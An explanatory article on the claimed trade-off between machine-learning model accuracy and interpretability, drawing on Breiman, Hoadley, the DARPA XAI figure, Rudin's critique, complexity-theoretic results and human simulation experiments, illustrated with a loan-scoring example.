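# The accuracy-interpretability trade-off in machine learning

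## The claim, its terms and the familiar figure

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off, sometimes called the performance-explainability trade-off, is the claim that the machine-learning models that predict best are also the hardest for people to understand. Textbooks and research programmes often show it as a falling curve, with deep neural networks at the accurate, opaque end and small decision trees at the less accurate, easily understood end. The claim has two parts. Nobody can work through a model built from hundreds of trees or millions of weights, and no simpler model can match its accuracy. Either part could be true while the other is false. A bank or a hospital that accepts both will expect to make more errors if it chooses a model whose decisions it can explain.

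### Seven models for one loan

A single example can introduce the model families at issue. A bank holds records of past borrowers in rows and columns and knows which of them defaulted. Such data is tabular, meaning that every column has a meaning of its own. Suppose that three columns matter: debt as a percentage of income, late payments in the past year, and the average age of the borrower's accounts in years. A new applicant has a debt ratio of 40, two late payments and accounts five years old. (The numbers are illustrative.)

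A linear model gives each column one weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual version is logistic regression, in which the sum is the logarithm of the odds of default:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 0.03 × (debt ratio) + 0.6 × (late payments) − 0.1 × (account age)

For the applicant, the right-hand side is −3 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.1, so p, the probability of default, is about 25 per cent. One more late payment adds 0.6 to the sum for every applicant.

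A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a loan applicant has more than one late payment and whether their debt ratio is above 35. An applicant with a yes to both reaches a leaf, an end point of the tree. If 30 of the 100 past borrowers at that leaf defaulted, the estimated risk of default is 30 per cent. A scorecard adds small whole-number points for a few conditions. It might give three points for two or more late payments, two for a debt ratio above 35 and one for accounts younger than three years. The same applicant has five points, which a short table converts into a risk.

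A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up terms as a linear model does, but replaces each weight with a curve. The log-odds become b + f₁(debt ratio) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(account age). The curve for debt ratio may be flat up to 30 and rise steeply after that, which no single weight could express. Some GAMs also include a few terms that each depend on two columns. Anyone can plot the curves and read off how much each of the applicant's three values contributes to the log-odds.

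A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, each grown on a random sample of the data. A boosted-tree model also combines many trees, but they are small, and training adds them one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the applicant's three numbers through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A network can have anywhere from dozens to billions of weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a loan officer could name.

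Accuracy means how well a model predicts cases outside its training data, whatever the metric. The share of correct predictions is one metric, but it is sometimes a poor one. If five borrowers in a hundred default, a model that labels every borrower safe is right 95 per cent of the time but useless to the bank. A common alternative for such cases is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here a defaulter) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

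### What it takes to understand a model

An interpretable model is one whose makers have constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. A black box is a model too complicated for people to follow. The term can also mean a model that its owner keeps secret, which is a separate problem. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a second method produces afterwards. A bank that prefers a black box might use one to report, for instance, that late payments weighed most in a decision. Such an explanation may be useful and still leave the model's workings as obscure as before. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people explain their own decisions this way, without access to the brain's algorithms.

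Lipton also divides transparency, meaning an understanding of how the model itself works, into three notions. Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense by itself, as when a node in a tree reads "more than one late payment". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but for deep networks nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual procedures will work on a new problem.

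These notions rank the model families differently. A tree with ten thousand leaves is too large for anyone to hold in mind, but it may need only fifteen questions for any one applicant, so Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the computation needed for a single prediction. Each node in a forest can be read as plain language, but the forest's output is an average over hundreds of paths. Mathematicians understand the training procedure for a linear model very well, but with thousands of columns its sum is impractical to compute by hand. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, since large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

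Decomposability also has a weakness, because the weight on a column depends on which other columns are present. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has columns for old age, infancy or weak immunity. A person who reads such a weight as a fact about vaccines will be misled, even though the model is very simple.

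### From pruned trees to Breiman's grades

The language of trading accuracy for simplicity goes back at least to the early 1990s, when it described a somewhat different problem. In *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, Bohanec and Bratko (1994) started with a tree that was already completely accurate and asked how much of it they could cut before explaining it to someone. Users of decision-making software had requested versions of the knowledge at several levels of detail. Their example is a chess ending with a white king, a white rook and a black king, where a position with White to move is illegal if the black king is under attack. A tree of 21 nodes correctly classifies all 262,144 placements of the three pieces. Cut to four leaves, it still classifies about 98.45 per cent correctly. With five leaves the figure is about 99.57 per cent, so the last twelve nodes of the full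 tree add less than half a percentage point.

In this setting the trade-off is a theorem. Pruning replaces a branch with one leaf, which gives the majority answer for all the examples that reach it. Let m be the number of examples that the new leaf gets right, and m₁, m₂, …, mₖ the numbers that the old leaves got right. The increase in errors is

(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) − m

and this is never negative, because the majority in a whole group cannot outnumber the majorities of its parts added together. Accuracy can therefore only fall or stay the same as the tree shrinks. But accuracy here means agreement with the examples that the full tree already fits. Bohanec and Bratko are careful to set their problem apart from learning on noisy data, where a full-grown tree has absorbed errors along with the pattern and pruning can make it more accurate on new cases. Loan default belongs with the noisy problems,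 since two applicants with identical records can end differently, and there the theorem settles nothing.

Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had helped to create both decision trees and random forests, made the conflict into a general rule. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two groups. He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assumed a simple equation behind the data and estimated its parameters. The other 2 per cent, including Breiman, treated the process that produced the data as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. He wanted more statisticians to take this second approach.

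Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and supported the grade with an anecdote. In the late 1970s he had shown a large tree to a meeting of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer, and as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had known those fellows were dragging their feet. The judge had understood one split, so in Lipton's terms the story is about decomposability. Breiman gave trees a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because it is extremely hard to trace how a hundred trees arrive at a majority. He called the result the Occam dilemma, after the medieval maxim in favour of simplicity, because the simple and interpretable functions are not the most accurate predictors.

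Breiman supported the prediction grades by comparing the errors of a forest and a single tree on ten datasets. For the five smaller datasets, he held out a random tenth of the data, repeated this a hundred times, and averaged the errors. The five larger ones came with separate test sets.

| Dataset | Single tree, test error (%) | Forest, test error (%) | Share of the tree's errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
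| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4 |

The forest is more accurate than the single tree in every row of the table, but the margins vary widely. It makes almost three quarters fewer errors on letters but only about 4% fewer on diabetes, where both models misclassify about a quarter of the patients. The table compares the forest only with a single tree, and another interpretable model, such as a GAM or a good scorecard, might have come closer to the forest's accuracy.

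Another of Breiman's examples counts against his rule. For 155 hepatitis patients, predicting that everybody survives gives an error of 20.6 per cent, logistic regression on all 19 measurements gives 17.4 and a forest gives 12.3. The forest singled out two measurements that turned out to be near-duplicates. When Breiman ran logistic regression on one of them alone, the error was 15.7 per cent, lower than with all 19. The forest was still more accurate, and it had found the measurement on the same patients, which makes the one-measurement model look somewhat better than it is. Breiman concluded from such cases that one should seek accuracy first and extract understanding afterwards, because the aim of an analysis is reliable information about the data, and a simple formula is only one way to get it.

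### The fat scorecard

One of the comments printed with Breiman's paper came from Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO. Its engineers had built scorecards since the 1960s, much larger than the small example above. In Hoadley's simplified account, they started with 24 numbers, a customer's bills and payments over twelve months. From these they computed "characteristics" that a lender could recognise, such as how often in the last six months the customer had been more than two months behind. They divided each characteristic into intervals and gave each interval a weight. Hoadley points out that this is a GAM whose curves are step functions. They refined the method by sorting customers into about ten groups with a shallow tree and building a separate scorecard for each.

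Hoadley wanted something better than these grouped scorecards. He used logistic regression to fit one scorecard to all customers, choosing from 36 characteristics, while a typical scorecard had about 15. Versions with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 weights, and called it the Fat Scorecard. He then assumed that the effect of one characteristic must depend on others and tried adding corrections for particular groups of customers, but none helped. The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed, on the test sample, a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built earlier on the same data.

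He offered two explanations. One was that some characteristics probably stood in for the missing interactions. The other was that the scorecard was itself a sophisticated sort of neural network, with one hidden unit for each characteristic, which made it highly non-linear in the original bills and payments. He did not claim that the result would repeat on every dataset, and he gave no error rates. He also had three further test samples from one, two and three years later, which is rare in this literature. The Fat Scorecard beat the usual thinner one on all three. He reports no such test of the network, so it is unknown whether the network or the Fat Scorecard would have performed better in later years.

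Scoring one customer with the winning model takes 27 look-ups and a sum, which a person could do by hand. The individual weights are harder to interpret, since only one of the 162 was statistically significant at the usual level and Hoadley called their confidence intervals useless. He nevertheless graded the company's tree-plus-scorecard models above Breiman's A+, because clients insisted on them and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. He also proposed what he called the Ping-Pong theorem, that Breiman could beat the company's best result with a forest once he had seen it, and the company could then beat Breiman's result with a bigger scorecard.

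Breiman replied that developments in the field made the Fair, Isaac method an exception. He described a computer scientist at a money-management firm who predicted stock prices with large neural networks. To satisfy clients, the scientist fitted small trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. Breiman wrote that interpretability was a secondary goal "that can be finessed". The small trees were post-hoc explanations, and Breiman did not say how closely they matched the networks. The Fair, Isaac result came from one dataset at one company and cannot overturn a general rule, but Breiman had not counted how often a well-made additive model loses on accuracy.

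### A figure without data

The best-known picture of the trade-off comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), which invited proposals for a research programme that August, asserts "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It says that the highest-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are often less accurate.

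A day after the call came out, the programme's manager, David Gunning, presented it to prospective applicants. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), included a graph with "Prediction Accuracy" on the vertical axis and "Explainability" on the horizontal one. Fifteen labels name the techniques of the day. Some are broad families, such as neural nets, graphical models, ensemble methods (combinations of many models) and statistical models. Others are particular methods, including deep learning, random forests, support vector machines, Bayesian belief nets, Markov models and decision trees. The two extremes that the call describes are deep learning, which is accurate but hard to explain, and decision trees, which are easy to explain but less accurate. There is no label for scorecards or GAMs, the models on which Hoadley had based his case. The axes have no numbers,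 and the positions are not based on any dataset, metric or experiment, as the slide's heading, "Explainability (notional)", indicates.

DARPA used the graph to show applicants the empty region it wanted them to fill with techniques that would be more explainable at a high level of performance. Later slides in the talk add three ways to do this: deep networks that learn explainable features, new kinds of interpretable model, and methods that infer an explainable model from any black box. DARPA offered teams between $800,000 and $2 million a year for this work, which suggests that it did not consider the trade-off unavoidable.

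Three years later, Gunning and Aha printed the figure twice in a progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The vertical axis was now labelled "Learning Performance", and the word "notional" had moved from the drawing to the text, where a reader who copies only the figure will miss it. Gunning and Aha were more cautious about the inherent tension, writing only that there "seems to be" one. But they made a stronger claim about the most explainable methods, which the call had described as less accurate and they called "the least accurate". The article adds no measurements to support either change.

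Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, became the figure's chief critic with a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects that the figure isn't based on data and that its axes have no defined units. She also objects to the experiment it suggests, in which several algorithms run once on a static dataset and are scored by a fixed metric. People working on real problems revise their data and models over several rounds. For example, a loan analyst who sees the default curve dip at a debt ratio of exactly zero may discover that a clerk typed zero wherever the ratio was missing, then correct the column and refit the model. Rudin argues that an interpretable model makes such discoveries easier, and that the improvement from one round to the next can exceed the difference between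 algorithms in any one round.

Hoadley's account supports both objections. The characteristics that made his scorecards work came from repeated refinement by people who knew the business. He also found that the metrics his company used to fit models were seldom what clients wanted. A fraud department that can check only 0.5 per cent of transactions wants to save as much money as possible on those, and the model with the fewest misclassifications does not necessarily do that.

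Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agree with Rudin that people often assume the trade-off without thought and that this does harm. But they doubt that careful work on the inputs can always make a simple model as accurate as a complex one. They argue that some domains contain hidden patterns, meaning complex, non-linear combinations of many inputs. In image recognition and language, researchers spent decades on hand-made features that fell short of what deep networks later learned. People can see what is in a photograph without being able to describe it in terms of pixels. The argument is persuasive for the two or three fields whose history it rests on. It provides little evidence about a table of loan applicants, where the columns already mean something.

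Crook and colleagues also defend post-hoc explanations, which Rudin regards as unfaithful to the model, incomplete and mostly unhelpful. They cite a test of whether heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a network, depend on features relevant to the answer. Some heat-map methods passed and at least one failed, so faithfulness varies by method. They concede that such maps leave out weaker influences, which could matter a good deal if one of those influences is race.

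### Four claims in one curve

In much of this dispute, one side defends a different claim from the one the other side attacks. The falling curve can be read as at least four claims, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

Taken as a ranking, the curve means that, on average over many problems, the model families that people find harder to follow predict better. Breiman's grades are a claim of this kind. Testing it requires running many families on many datasets under the same conditions, measuring how well people understand each fitted model, and checking whether the ranking by accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by understanding. Breiman's table provides some of the accuracy results for two families. For understanding, he had the District N story and his own judgement. A single counterexample does not refute a claim about averages, so Breiman could accept Hoadley's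 scorecard and keep his rule. But the average is also a weak guide for a bank with one particular dataset, because that dataset may be an exception.

A different claim is that enlarging a model within a single family, by adding leaves, points or curves, improves its predictions. This can be tested by enlarging the model step by step and measuring its error on new cases at each size. Bohanec and Bratko's theorem guarantees improvement only on the examples that the tree already fits. The results on new cases vary. In the Fair, Isaac data, the scorecard with 27 characteristics beat the type with fewer, but going from 27 to 36 brought no improvement. In Breiman's hepatitis data, predictions got worse when the number of inputs rose from one to nineteen. Even where a larger model predicts better, this is no evidence that one has to leave the family for a black box.

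The strongest claim is about the best model that anyone could attain for a given dataset. Write R(f) for the error of model f on new cases and k for a limit on complexity, such as ten leaves or five conditions. The cost of interpretability is then

gap(k) = (lowest R(f) among models within the limit k) − (lowest R(f) among all models)

The gap cannot be negative, because the second search covers every model in the first. In this narrow sense, a limit never improves the best attainable model. The open question is whether the gap is zero, too small to matter, or large. If an interpretable model matches the best black box on a dataset, then as far as anyone can tell there is no gap for that dataset. Showing that a gap exists requires searching all the models within the limit or proving that none of them can do better. A failed attempt to build a simple model is not enough. Crook and colleagues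 note that no fast general method is known even for finding the optimal decision tree. Rudin's case against a gap relies partly on what she and others call the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose error is close to the best. If this set is large, she expects it to contain a simple model. Crook and colleagues answer that she has shown neither that the set is usually large nor that a large one must contain a simple model.

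Their own version of the trade-off is that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. Because this claim covers only some tasks, it is far weaker than the curve, and one task with a proven gap would establish it. The curve doesn't specify any task, which can lead readers to expect a gap in all of them.

The last claim is that accurate interpretable models take more effort to find. One may exist for the bank's data, but finding it may take months of an expert's time, whereas boosted trees are ready by the evening. Crook and colleagues therefore add time to the trade-off as a third dimension. For any fixed amount of time, there is a Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither accuracy nor interpretability can improve without reducing the other. More time may move the whole frontier outward. Their graph is also an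 idealized drawing without data. They insist that both sides get equal time, so if one team gets a year to refine its inputs, the other should get a year to analyze its black box.

Testing the role of effort would take more than a table of error rates. Organisers would give teams of similar skill the same data and the same number of hours, let some use any model, limit the complexity of the others' models, and compare the results at several deadlines. If the difference in accuracy shrank as the deadlines lengthened, it would reflect the extra work needed to build an accurate model under the limit. If it persisted, it would begin to look like a difference in the accuracy that can be attained. Hoadley's comparison is close to this, with two models from the same company on the same data, but he does not record how many hours went into either.

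## Why large models cannot be worked through by hand

Computing a prediction takes a finite number of steps, so anyone can count them and estimate how long a person would need. Suppose a person takes two seconds to compare a number with a threshold and five seconds to multiply two numbers. These rates are illustrative and ignore additions, rest and mistakes.

| Model | Steps for one prediction | Time by hand |
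|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, four levels | 4 comparisons | 8 seconds |
| Tiny neural network (3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 1 output) | 12 multiplications | 1 minute |
| Random forest, 500 trees with 12 comparisons each | 6,000 comparisons | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Linear model, 10,000 columns | 10,000 multiplications | about 14 hours |
| Neural network (784 inputs, 128 hidden units, 10 outputs) | 101,632 multiplications | about 141 hours |
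| Language model, 8 billion weights, one token | 8 billion multiplications | about 1,270 years |

The network with 784 inputs is the size one might use to read a handwritten digit from a 28 × 28 pixel image. It has 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 connections, and each requires one multiplication. The estimate for the language model assumes that every weight is used to process every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Someone who multiplied five times faster would still need about 250 years for each token.

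As Lipton argued, a model's size matters as well as its family. The tiny network is more than 800 times quicker to run than the linear model. How simple a model must be depends on the person using it, but this ambiguity disappears after a few orders of magnitude, as *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) observes, and the table spans almost ten.

The work can also vary from one input to another. If the linear model's 10,000 columns record which words occur in an email, and the email contains 200 different words, the other 9,800 terms are zero and the sum takes about 17 minutes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured such differences by counting every operation a trained model performs on a given input. In their decision tree example, one input reaches a leaf after five branchings and another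 after ten. Each branching takes three operations, to fetch a value, check whether the node is a leaf and choose a branch. The leaf takes two more, for totals of 17 and 32 operations. The researchers proposed the count as a stand-in for human effort and tested it on people, some of whom needed more than half an hour to work through a very small network.

### An output without a reason

A person who finished the 141 hours of multiplication would have the network's output but might still not know why the network produced it. This is hardly a problem with a small tree, because the four answers along the path fully explain the result.

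Suppose that in a forest of 500 trees, 290 predict that an applicant will default and 210 do not. Most of the trees may ask about late payments, but at different thresholds and after different questions. Removing any single path would barely change the average, so no one path explains the output. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) say that people find combined trees harder to understand than single ones because they can no longer trace one path to the output.

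In a neural network, even individual units can be hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Each property of the input that a network detects, such as the presence of a date, is called a feature. A leading explanation for units that respond to several features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber units, they cannot each have their own unit, so some units must respond to several features.

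*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied small networks trained on artificial data, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. A network can do this by assigning each feature an arrow from the centre of a circle, with the arrows 72 degrees apart, and using its two units to hold the coordinates of a point. If only the first feature is active, the point is at the tip of the first arrow. The network can read off each feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. The result is 1 for the first arrow, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the first feature remains.

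The method fails when several features are active together, so it works best for rare ones. If each feature is active in one input out of a hundred, independently of the others, any given pair is active together in one input out of 10,000. The network therefore gains capacity while making few additional errors, but anyone who inspects one of the two units sees a number that combines contributions from at least four of the five features.

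Elhage and colleagues report that some units in real networks correspond to single features, but that this seems rare in large language models. Whether superposition is the main reason for this remains open. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks with very few connections so that concepts would be less spread out, and they call superposition only a hypothesized cause.

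### Questions about a refused loan

Computers can run most of these models in a fraction of a second, and they could also search for the reasons behind a model's decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard that search is in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They defined several questions about a model's decision. For a given question, they called one class of models more interpretable than another if the exact answer is easier to compute for the first class. The models they studied take only yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

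The small scorecard from the loan example gave the applicant three points for late payments and two for a high debt ratio, but not the single point for young accounts. If the bank refuses anyone with at least four points, this applicant, with five, does not get the loan.

- What is the smallest change that flips the output? Here one column is enough. Without the late payments the applicant would have two points, and with a lower debt ratio three.
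- What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output? The late payments and the debt ratio together guarantee a refusal, whatever the age of the accounts. Neither is enough alone.
- Does a given set of inputs fix the output? For the late payments alone, the answer is no.
- If the bank knows only some of the columns, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a refusal? Given the late payments, there are four ways to fill in the other two columns, and three of them lead to a refusal.

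Three yes-or-no columns allow eight different applicants, few enough for a person to check. With a hundred columns there are about 10³⁰, so even a computer needs a shortcut. Complexity theory classifies problems by whether a shortcut exists for every case. A polynomial-time method takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but again nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, since even checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, and theorists believe they are harder still. These rankings rest on standard but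 unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP.

Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of model. Free binary decision diagrams generalize decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. Perceptrons are linear models that output yes when a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are ordinary neural networks with hidden layers.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
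|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that fixes the output | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set fix the output? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A perceptron is easy to analyse because it adds up the contributions of its columns. To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, a computer ranks the columns by how strongly each supports the decision and flips the strongest first. To find the smallest set of columns that guarantees the decision, it fixes the strongest first until the rest can no longer reverse it. A decision tree has no such ranking, because the effect of one column depends on the values of others. The smallest change is still easy to find by working up from the leaves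 and recording at each node the fewest changes that would lead to the opposite answer. But finding the smallest set that guarantees the decision may require searching through an exponential number of sets, even though each one is easy to check.

Neural networks are harder to analyze because their units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) is a NOT gate, and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an AND gate. Since a network built from such units can reproduce any logical formula, answering exact questions about a network can require solving hard logic problems. For example, checking whether a network gives the same output for every input may mean checking whether a complicated formula is always true.

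These results hold for networks with only a few layers, so they cannot show that deeper networks are harder to explain. To compare networks of different depths, Barceló and colleagues used a finer scale of difficulty. They showed that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, given a further unproved assumption and a limit on the number of digits in each weight. The proof requires a wide gap in depth, so it does not show that each additional layer makes explanation harder.

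### Where the results contradict the usual ranking

A network is at least as hard as the other two models on every question in the table, which agrees with common opinion. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Linear models are easier for finding the smallest set that fixes a decision, while trees are easier for counting completions. One of the four questions is intractable in the worst case even for decision trees, which Breiman graded A+ and DARPA placed at the explainable end of its graph.

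Counting completions is easier for perceptrons than for multilayer networks, even though it also places both in the same complexity class. Barceló and colleagues show that the count is easy for a perceptron if its weights are small whole numbers, like the points on some scorecards, and that a computer can approximate it efficiently even when they are not. Neither result holds for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

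The ranking changes again when the explanation must cover the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares explanations of one decision with explanations that hold for every possible input. For a whole model, a set of columns fixes the output if changing the other columns could never change anyone's decision. Finding the smallest such set has the following difficulty.

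| Model class | Smallest set for one decision | Smallest set for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

On the global question, linear models are in the same class as neural networks, and only the decision diagrams are easy. The loan scorecard shows how a linear model can be obscure in this way. If the bank raises its threshold from four points to five, it refuses only applicants with both a high debt ratio and late payments. The point for young accounts is still on the card but can never change a decision. This is easy to see with three columns. With hundreds of columns and precise weights, checking whether one column matters may require searching for a combination of the others that brings the total close enough to the threshold for that column to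 change the decision.

Trees and networks are easier to explain globally for a different reason. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, which are sets of columns from which none can be dropped, and these sets may differ in size. Bassan and colleagues prove that the model as a whole has exactly one minimal set. A computer can therefore find it by trying to remove each column once, in any order. For a network, each attempt is still a hard problem, but there are only as many attempts as columns.

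### Forests, votes and additive models

The 2025 work on ensembles returns to the question of why a forest is harder to explain than a tree. Bassan and colleagues considered the questions in Barceló's table and one more, the Shapley value, which divides the credit for an output among the columns. For a model with n columns, the Shapley value of column i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

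where the sum runs over all sets S of other columns and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are known. In effect, the formula averages how much the expected output changes when column i becomes known, over all the orders in which one could reveal the columns.

For a single tree, four of these five questions can be answered in polynomial time, the exception being finding the smallest set that fixes the output. For an ensemble of trees, all five are intractable, even if every tree has a small, constant size. If the number of trees is fixed instead, the same four questions can again be answered in polynomial time. The known methods take time that grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each, which is the number of ways to choose one leaf from every tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, but 500 trees with ten leaves each give 10⁵⁰⁰. Bassan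 and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones, which someone who reads trees by eye might not expect.

Linear models become harder to analyze when they vote on a decision. Even with two models, finding the smallest change to the input that flips the decision is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the voting, because adding the two weighted sums and comparing the total with one threshold would produce an ordinary linear model.

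Generalized additive models fall in the middle. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that the difficulty depends on the question, the values a column can take and how the model represents its curves. If each column has a short list of possible values, finding the smallest change that alters an output, or the smallest set of columns that fixes it, takes polynomial time for any kind of curve. A computer finds the highest and lowest point of each curve, ranks the columns by how far they could move the total, and then proceeds much as it would for a perceptron.

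The method still works with continuous columns if the curves are splines (smoothly joined polynomials), because a formula gives their highest and lowest points. It fails for neural additive models, in which a separate neural network computes each curve. For these models, finding the smallest change is NP-complete, as it is for an unrestricted network. Bassan and colleagues report that the problem is also NP-complete for explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are GAMs whose curves come from boosted trees. Many methods for fitting GAMs first divide each column into a limited number of intervals, which makes the problem easy again.

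The difficulty also depends on the form of the output. Shapley values for a numerical output, such as the log-odds of default, are easy to compute for a GAM with spline curves or a short list of values per column, because each column's share depends on its own curve. For the yes-or-no decision, the same calculation is #P-complete, because the threshold makes the effect of one column depend on all the others. It becomes manageable if the columns have few values and the model rounds its terms coarsely enough. A bank may therefore find it much easier to explain an applicant's score than to calculate exactly how much each column contributed to the refusal.

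### Worst cases and human difficulty

Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, and they list its reliance on worst cases as a limitation. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly for every possible model, but many particular models may be easy. For example, in a four-level tree, the four columns on the applicant's path are enough to fix the output, so a search for the smallest such set only has to check sets of three or fewer. The tree tests at most 15 columns, which leaves fewer than 600 sets to check. For larger models, the work on ensembles suggests general-purpose logic solvers, which researchers already use to explain forests exactly, although these can also be slow in the worst case.

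A problem that is easy for a computer can still have an answer that is useless to a person. For example, a perceptron might give equal weight to 10,000 yes-or-no columns and answer yes if at least half of them are yes. A computer can almost instantly find the smallest set of columns whose values guarantee a yes, but that set contains 5,000 columns. The complexity class describes how much work it takes to find an explanation, regardless of how long or strange the explanation is.

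An additive model can be easy for a person to understand even when an exact question about it is intractable. If a neural network computes one of the model's curves, finding that curve's exact maximum can be intractable because the answer has to account for every possible input, including a narrow spike at debt ratios no applicant has ever had. A loan officer looking at a plot of the curve would miss the spike but still understand how the model treats nearly all real applicants.

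## Experiments in which people predict a model's output

An experimenter can test how well a loan officer understands a model by asking the officer to predict its output. In forward simulation, the officer sees an applicant's record and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the officer also sees the output for that record and predicts what it would be if the record changed in a given way. For the applicant with five points on the loan scorecard, the correct forward answer is a refusal. If one of the two late payments turns out to be an error, the total falls to two and the correct counterfactual answer is an approval.

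A participant can do well on either task without understanding the model. If the model approves nearly everyone, a participant can score well by always answering "approve". If the model is usually correct, a participant who knows the subject can judge each case independently and still match the model most of the time. Careful experimenters therefore include equal numbers of each output. They also choose cases where outside knowledge doesn't help, or include as many of the model's mistakes as its correct outputs.

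### Running a model by hand

Slack and colleagues proposed counting operations as a stand-in for human effort. They gave 1,000 online participants three models to run: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three units per hidden layer. The artificial data had two to five columns, labeled with letters. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other two models, participants filled in a worksheet that showed which numbers to multiply and add. They then saw the same input with one value changed and had to give the new output. They could refer to their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet.

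The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50 per cent on each task.

| Model | Original input correct (%) | Altered input correct (%) | Both correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77 | 77 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 64 | 62 | 46 |
| Neural network | 60 | 54 | 36 |

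The tree was clearly the easiest model on both tasks. Logistic regression was clearly easier than the network only on the altered input, where participants with the network did no better than chance. On the original input, the difference between the two could be luck. Slack and colleagues suggest that this is because the worksheets were so similar, since the network's worksheet repeated the logistic regression's steps for each unit.

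The success rates overstate how many participants could work out each model's output, because a guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If a share k of participants worked out the answer and the rest guessed, the expected success rate is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the success rate minus one. For the original input, this gives 54 per cent for the tree, 27 per cent for logistic regression and 20 per cent for the network. These estimates are rough, since some participants may have made arithmetic slips rather than guessed. Still, they suggest that almost half of the participants failed to trace a small tree and that most could not complete a logistic regression with at most five columns, although both models are generally considered interpretable.

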